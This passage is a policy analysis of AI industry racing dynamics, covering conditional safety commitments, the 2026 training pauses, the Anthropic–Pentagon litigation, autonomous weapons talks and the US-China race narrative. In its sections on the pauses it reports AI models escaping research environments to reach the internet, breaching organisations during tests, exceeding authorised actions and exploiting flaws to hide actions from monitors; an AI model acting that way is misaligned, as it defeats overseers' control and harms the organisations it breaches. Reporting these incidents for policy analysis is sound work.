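OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own precautions can achieve. For example, OpenAI accomplishes little by refusing to help a terrorist who can get the same help from another chatbot. This argument is reasonable for misuse but much weaker for loss of control, because each uncontrolled AI system adds a separate chance of disaster. If two such systems each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19%, nearly double the risk from a single system.

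The third condition also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards a great deal. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless newcomer's rate 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be the safer of the two. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all drop to 3, and the newcomer would in effect have set the industry's standard. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether a change satisfies it, with oversight from a board committee. Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out the clause when OpenAI published it.

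### Anthropic's "significant lead"

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if its rivals don't. It still promises to delay development in some situations involving "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

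| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
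| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close and at least one of them is careless | No promise to delay |

The policy lists the first three situations but omits the fourth, where the economic models predict the deepest cuts to safety.

The first promise closely resembles a result from the Armstrong model: if rivals can see the leader's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic does not say how large a "significant" lead is, and it judges for itself whether it has one. Since Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the promise may seldom apply.

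The second promise, to hold back if rivals do, is easier to defend. It is a sensible policy in a stag hunt, and it gives rivals something to gain by being careful, which a promise to stop regardless of what they do would not. But one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether all its rivals are being careful. If several developers adopted the same rule, each might wait for the others to publish proof of their caution.

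### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the admission could trigger expensive precautions or even a pause. A company in that position will be tempted to read ambiguous results as a pass. Anthropic's own record shows some sign of this difficulty. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached a threshold for automating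 AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report anyway.

Critics reply that Anthropic gave up the part of the policy that mattered. In the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who takes "significant responsibility" for the change points out that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also accepts that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if other developers did not. A commenter replied that the policy could have stated such a condition directly, and called the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive".

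The commenter is right about the old policy's wording. Anthropic's summary of the October 2024 version describes a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, with no mention of rivals. Max Tegmark told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives", but that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had always talked so much about safety.

A rival deciding whether to slow down would also consider how easily Anthropic can change its policy. The company's board can amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and Anthropic published three more versions between April and the end of May 2026. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other companies already create, both the board and the trust must approve, and Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors. In one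 of the spring revisions, Anthropic also clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks fit. Much therefore depends on what developers choose to do when problems appear, as several did in 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then let work resume case by case. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

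Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause brought significant costs and delays to frontier research. New monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the monitored activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, told TIME in an interview quoted by Forkast that "we are very far from everything running back to normal".

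OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. Four days later, OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first for any of its models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that OpenAI also said Astra would come out "soon", with limits on its advanced hacking features.

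The 2025 framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards. By late August OpenAI had isolated untrusted code, tightened network restrictions and expanded monitoring, so the restart may have complied with the framework. But OpenAI wrote the standard, judged its own compliance and decided when to restart.

The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but by OpenAI's count the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it began around 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously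 unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results | A research model reached the internet |
| Length | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | 11 days |
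| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work | Tests of OpenAI's own security by AI agents |

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision delayed the model's release but did not pause training.

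*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published by Anthropic on 31 August, announced that the company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

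### What rivals could gain from a pause

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, a little over a quarter of a typical lead if that lead is about three months. The real loss was probably smaller in August, when some training continued, and larger for the run that OpenAI held back. Anthropic paused at about the same time as OpenAI's first pause, so each company would have had less to gain from the other's delay.

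It is hard to tell whether rivals used the time to catch up. A launch during those weeks would be weak evidence, because companies often finish a model weeks before they release it. Better evidence would be a rival shifting computing power or researchers to training when OpenAI stopped, but developers do not publish that information.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, with internet access barred during training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company did not announce this until 23 October. For three weeks, a competitor relying on OpenAI's public statements could have thought the pause was still in force.

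### Stopping after an incident and slowing in advance

OpenAI's September pause followed a model's escape, and it could end once the company had found and repaired the weaknesses that let the model out. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since an escaped model can damage the company's own systems and expose it to lawsuits. A developer doesn't need its rivals' agreement to pause for such repairs.

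Slowing down before a problem appears is harder to justify to investors. The company has no specific fault to fix, and it can't say when the delay will end, because that depends on when safety research catches up. Gan's racing labs refuse this kind of delay even when it would make all of them better off.

The August pause falls between the two. OpenAI cited both Astra's test results and the break-in. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety. The pause is the best evidence in the 2026 record that a written threshold can stop work before a particular model does harm. But OpenAI was still dealing with the break-in when the results arrived, so it is impossible to say whether the results alone would have led to the pause.

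These pauses are also some evidence against Tan's forecast that a limited AI disaster would change little, because developers responded to accidents within weeks, at real loss to themselves and without a deal. However, Tan was writing about states, and pausing for a few weeks to repair a research environment is a much smaller concession than giving up a race. Anthropic came closest to slowing in advance when it postponed its next training run to January 2027, but this did not interrupt its releases.

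### Calls for companies to slow down together

Some insiders wanted more than separate pauses. In July 2026 employees of AI companies called for coordination in a letter entitled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei took up the theme on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps:

1. Developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies.
2. The industry coordinates on how fast to advance.
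3. Governments and companies cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right", which does not commit his company to anything.

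Companies made their firmest promises about admitting evaluators, which was the easiest step. A company can do this on its own, and it loses little speed unless the evaluators have the power to stop a training run. Coordinating on pace is harder because each company must give up speed in return for promises it cannot enforce. Altman had already said in August that the industry needed "shared safety standards", but OpenAI acted alone in the meantime.

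### Why an agreement is difficult

Competition law is one obstacle. It exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to sell less, because customers then pay more for worse products. An agreement to postpone better AI models could look much the same to a regulator, whatever the motive. Felstead lists limits on output among the main antitrust concerns about cooperation on AI safety, along with price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. He thinks the possibility of a case may discourage companies from cooperating even if they would win.

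The law does not prevent all cooperation. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has an arrangement for sharing safety information. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. But these projects leave each company free to train and release whatever it likes. Felstead also lists an agreement to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. This form of cooperation is the most likely to slow the race, but it also most resembles a restriction on output.

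American regulators could reduce the uncertainty about which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. Until 2024 their joint position was that competitors sometimes need to collaborate, and that consumers can benefit. Anthropic asked for guidance on safety coordination that year. Felstead proposes new guidance, or legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. A law that set the same limits for every developer would go further, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other.

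An agreement would also have to cover enough of the competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's six members do not include Musk's company or DeepSeek, so even a pact among all six would leave out serious rivals, some of them in China. Those rivals could use the pause to catch up, which would give the members a reason to abandon the pact. Anthropic's policy has the same weakness, because its promise to match its competitors' caution applies only if all of them are careful.

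Members would have trouble checking on each other too. Almost everything the public knows about the 2026 pauses comes from the companies that paused. OpenAI continued "smaller-scale" training in August. To check how small that training was, a rival would need to see which jobs were running on OpenAI's computers, and this could reveal the research methods OpenAI most wants to protect.

Even outsiders invited to review a company see only part of what it does. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system had found several new vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Evaluators might be able to check such repairs, and could notice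 if a large training run began during an agreed pause, but only at companies that let them work inside.

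## How military uses of AI keep the pressure up

A developer that wants to slow down may also have to answer to the armed forces that use its models. Military demand can keep a race going in four ways:

- The same models serve offices and armies, so a company's restraint can look like its country's weakness.
- Military buyers may favour whichever supplier sets the fewest conditions.
- Weapons that decide in seconds push an opponent to remove its own human delays.
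- Inspectors can't count software as they count missiles, so neither side can easily prove that it is holding back.

The claim about buyers has the most detailed evidence, because Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over conditions in 2026 and Anthropic sued.

### One model for offices and armies

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national security users. By January 2026 its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. China's armed forces also buy from the commercial sector. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most of the Chinese armed forces' AI equipment suppliers were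 private technology companies founded after 2010.

A country that stops improving general-purpose AI gives up civilian and military benefits together, whereas it can stop building missiles without making its banks or hospitals less productive. A general may therefore see a proposal to slow the whole industry as partial disarmament. Foreign planners may see a new data centre as part of a military build-up, because they can't tell from outside whether it will serve civilians, the military or both.

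Safeguards can also cause friction. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic fixed the problem, but government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in their case against the company. The court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

The overlap is only partial. A developer can sell the military a version with different limits, as Anthropic did, and older models may be good enough for much routine military work, such as sorting reports.

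### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Musk's company xAI got agreements of the same size that summer. In the autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two against lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

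On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", and so a danger to national security, or might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law for emergencies, to compel the company to supply it without restrictions.

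Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including nonmilitary work.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Altman said it included principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. These sound much like the two limits Anthropic had kept. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked.

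The Pentagon formally applied the label on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
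|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A military procurement law | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Early order | Suspended the government's measures in March | Refused to suspend the label on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Central reason | The government was punishing criticism | Anthropic's motives don't matter under this law |

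In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the label. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and ruled only that it could not punish Anthropic as it had.

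In the appeals court, however, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

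As a result, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies may still buy it, and Lin's ruling still blocks the wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

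### What other suppliers could learn from the dispute

The contract was too small to force a frontier developer to comply, since $200 million would have covered only about two days of Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The wider boycott was a much greater threat, which according to Anthropic's evidence would cost the company several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. If the courts keep blocking such boycotts, a developer that keeps its conditions risks losing military work, but not its business with all the military's other suppliers.

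The dispute supports the claim that military buyers prefer suppliers with fewer conditions, but there are two complications. First, OpenAI says it kept similar limits, so the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits themselves than to a supplier that enforced its own and publicly criticised the government. Second, the government remained interested in Anthropic's best model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. White House officials discussed working with the company on it in April, and the National Security Agency was starting to use it, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. A supplier with a capability that nobody else offers can apparently keep some conditions, which gives developers another reason to want to be ahead.

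Other companies had loosened their rules before the Pentagon made its demand. OpenAI removed a blanket ban on military use in January 2024. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika justified the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they said democracies should lead.

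These limits would not have slowed the development of more capable models, because they applied only to how customers used finished ones. They matter to the race indirectly, because if a company loses business for refusing two uses, its directors have reason to worry about what would happen if it held back a model the Pentagon was waiting for.

### Weapons that leave no time to ask

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a person steers them and decides when to fire.

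Suppose two navies face each other in a narrow strait. One navy's officer needs 20 seconds to approve a shot, and the other's computer needs two. If the first shot decides the fight, the slower navy has a strong reason to take its officer out of the decision, even if it would prefer that both sides used officers. Once both have automated, neither is faster, but both have lost a check on mistakes.

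Requiring a human to approve every shot could prevent many mistaken attacks. If each navy's sensors pick up 1,000 ambiguous objects a year, and its software mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack, the two sides together will have one false alarm every five years on average. If officers catch nine in ten of these, one gets through every 50 years. An officer with only two seconds to decide would catch far fewer, so the rule may achieve little unless it also gives officers time to think.

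Speed matters less when planners have days to choose a target. Commanders also have reason to keep control, since a weapon that misidentifies targets can kill their own troops.

There is little public evidence about how far armies have gone in removing people from these decisions. The American military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 conflict with Iran but said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that diplomats are increasingly worried about autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But as Anews points out, public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in a particular attack.

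### Official policy in Washington and Beijing

Hegseth's January order was part of a broader AI strategy. In that strategy, he also told the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and accepted imperfect alignment (AI that doesn't quite do what its makers intended) as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude before approving it for use, so a 30-day target would leave them little time. The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons was more cautious. It called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", although this does not require a person to approve each attack.

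China's official papers combine military ambition with calls for restraint. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and its policy of military-civil fusion encourages the armed forces to draw on commercial technology. In 2021 China urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. A year later it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon after launch and that the weapon can learn to go beyond what humans expect. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, as the proposal seems to require, the ban would cover hardly any weapons that armed forces would want.

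Each government can find reasons for alarm in the other's documents. An American planner can cite military-civil fusion as proof that every Chinese developer works for the army, and a Chinese planner can cite Hegseth's deadline. The two countries have agreed on one limit. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, but neither country had much to gain by cheating, since no leader is likely to want a machine to make that decision.

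### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. According to InfoCom, about 100 countries at a conference in November 2026 wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

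Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the main proposal shrank over the week:

1. A clear majority first supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday the text proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law.
3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday it proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding.
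4. By 3:30 a.m. the prohibitions and restrictions had gone, and states would "elaborate" an instrument instead of negotiating one.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames Russia for the last change and both Russia and the United States for the earlier weakening. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more positive. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), she said a binding treaty was still possible, since the experts now have two years to draft the instrument and may recommend that it be binding. But the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and the new mandate keeps the veto.

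In an October resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument on autonomous weapons. These states could write a treaty outside the convention, as some observers and former officers suggest. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable and discourage some exports, but it would do little to reassure an army whose main rival had not signed.

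### Checking what software does

An agreement on military AI would be hard to check, even between willing governments. Nuclear inspectors could count missiles and silos. A drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner can convert either kind to the other with a software update.

Suppose an army promises that all 1,000 of its drones need human approval to strike, but secretly removes the requirement from 50. Inspectors who can read the software and choose 20 drones at random have nearly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one violation. If the army has a day's warning and can restore the old software, the inspectors have almost no chance. They would do better with records that the army can't alter, showing who approved each strike and when. But those records would also show an enemy how the army fights.

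The Anthropic case illustrates how hard this is. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. If an American company can't check how its own government uses its product, a Chinese inspector is unlikely to do better. The Pentagon can't see everything either. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

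A limit on training new frontier models may be easier to verify than a limit on using existing ones. Training takes many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, and big data centres are visible in satellite images. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training runs from ordinary customer use, and better training methods might reduce the computing power needed to build a forbidden model.

### Deterrence by sabotage

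*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain a race between states that don't trust each other. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that feared domination by a rival would sabotage the rival's AI project before it succeeded. It could begin by secretly corrupting a training run and, if that failed, attack power stations or data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

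In the original prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 1 for holding back alone. Suppose a state that holds back also sabotages a rival that races, and the sabotage works with probability *m*.

1. Suppose the rival holds back. A state that races gets 4 if the rival's sabotage fails and, say, 1 if it succeeds, or 4 − 3*m* on average. That is worse than the 3 from mutual restraint if *m* is above one third.
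2. Suppose the rival races. A state that holds back and sabotages gets 3 if it stops the rival and 1 if it doesn't, or 1 + 2*m* on average. That is better than the 2 from racing if *m* is above one half.

When *m* is above one half, each state does best to hold back, regardless of what it expects the other to do. This result is stronger than what reassurance can achieve, and it does not require a treaty.

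The main objections are that *m* is low or that sabotage would do serious harm to the saboteur. A state has to notice the rival's project in time, but a decisive advance might come from a better method that spies overlook. The state also has to do lasting damage, but developers can keep copies of a model in several places and spread training across many sites, so an attack might delay them by only a few weeks. The victim may also strike back. If retaliation lowers the saboteur's payoff by 0.5 on average, *m* has to be above three quarters instead of one half in the second calculation, and a war between nuclear powers would do far more harm than that.

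It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent an obvious event, but a bid for AI dominance could look like a company growing normally to serve its many customers. A nervous government might attack a harmless project, or fail to stop a dangerous one because each step looked small. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities. The threat of attack would also give states a reason to bury and hide their data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to verify. The threat of sabotage might give states more time to negotiate, but it looks too unreliable to replace negotiations.

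### Arms race or ordinary modernisation

Some analysts reject the phrase "arms race" for military uses of AI. They argue that armies have always adopted new technology and that much military AI does routine work such as maintaining engines or translating documents. In an arms race, each side builds faster because the other does, whereas a modernising army would buy much the same things even if its rival did not modernise.

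The available spending figures look more like modernisation than an arms race. The analytics firm Govini found that Pentagon investment in AI, big data and cloud computing rose from $5.6 billion in 2011 to $7.4 billion in 2016, or about 6% a year. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, a little over 1% of the roughly $1 trillion total. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that China's military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. These figures cover different things, so they can't show who is ahead or how fast the totals are growing.

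Military budgets leave out the largest cost, which is commercial investment in AI. Planned American investment in AI for 2026 is over $700 billion, nearly all of it commercial, and the armed forces can use the resulting models for comparatively little money. Military capability can therefore grow quickly even when the military budget is small.

Figures on deployment are scarcer. Anthropic got its Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review, which is slow for a crash programme. Hegseth's 30-day target is the best evidence for an arms race, because an army that was only modernising would have little reason to accept less reliable software to get it a few months sooner. But the target doesn't show how fast software is actually deployed, and evidence of an arms race would have to show that purchases on one side followed purchases on the other. For now, commercial competition seems to set the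 pace of AI development, and military demand mostly makes it politically harder to slow down.

### Secrecy and soldiers' lives

People who worry about military AI seldom have evidence comparable to the chat logs that families can show a court when they blame a chatbot for a death. Many details of Claude's military use became public only because Anthropic sued. If an official says that a human approved every strike, voters have no way to check, and people campaigning for a rule would have the same trouble finding out whether the army obeyed it.

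Officials can also appeal to the safety of soldiers. Trump accused Anthropic of putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk, our Troops in danger", and Hegseth said the company's terms would never outweigh the lives of American troops. The argument has some merit, since a system that spots an ambush a minute earlier may save a patrol. A politician who voted to delay such a system might have to face the families of soldiers who died without it, and would get no thanks for an accident the delay prevented. War also makes judges more deferential. When the appeals court refused to suspend the label in April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering with the supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

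Concern for soldiers can also be a reason for restraint, because they are closest to an unreliable weapon. Retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services are well placed to make that case, and a group of them filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another. Workers may have more influence here than voters because they know more about what their companies are building and can refuse to build it. This is partly why the 2018 protest at Google worked, but in 2026 Hegseth could turn to several other suppliers.

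## The belief that the United States is in a race with China

Hegseth's 30-day target and Trump's refusal to slow down are both based on the assumption that China is racing too. In a stag hunt, that assumption can keep a race going even if it is wrong. It can also contribute to a security dilemma, because Americans who are certain that China is racing will restrict its access to chips, which gives Chinese officials a reason to build faster.

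Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead, but it still built a thousand Minuteman missiles.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race can itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They suggested that researchers describe AI in ways that promote cooperation between countries.

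### How the idea reached Washington

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon used these fears to their advantage, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That same year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese competitors.

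Defence suppliers made the same case for military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The available figures for military spending don't support this. The Pentagon requested about $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that China's military spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about twice the first request and slightly less than the second. Wang may have been counting more than military spending, but private investment is far higher in the United States.

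Under President Biden, the idea became government strategy. In 2021, a commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared that November, some officials came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently.

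Trump's officials still described a race with China but changed the policy. Some of them doubt that AGI is close, and David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, selling chips to China can help America win. Nvidia, which makes the chips, agrees, while Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip sales so that China falls further behind. Both sides appeal to the race, so agreeing that it exists does little to settle which policy to adopt.

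Opponents of regulation have used the argument too. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

Transformer is not neutral. Its article draws on a paper that the article's author was writing with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the research and fellowships that shaped Biden's policy. The article discloses both connections. Its description of current policy is easy to confirm: 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out that the White House's AI plan is called "Winning the Race". But a company can profit from a true warning, so we can't infer from the history of lobbying whether China is racing.

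### What Chinese policy aims at

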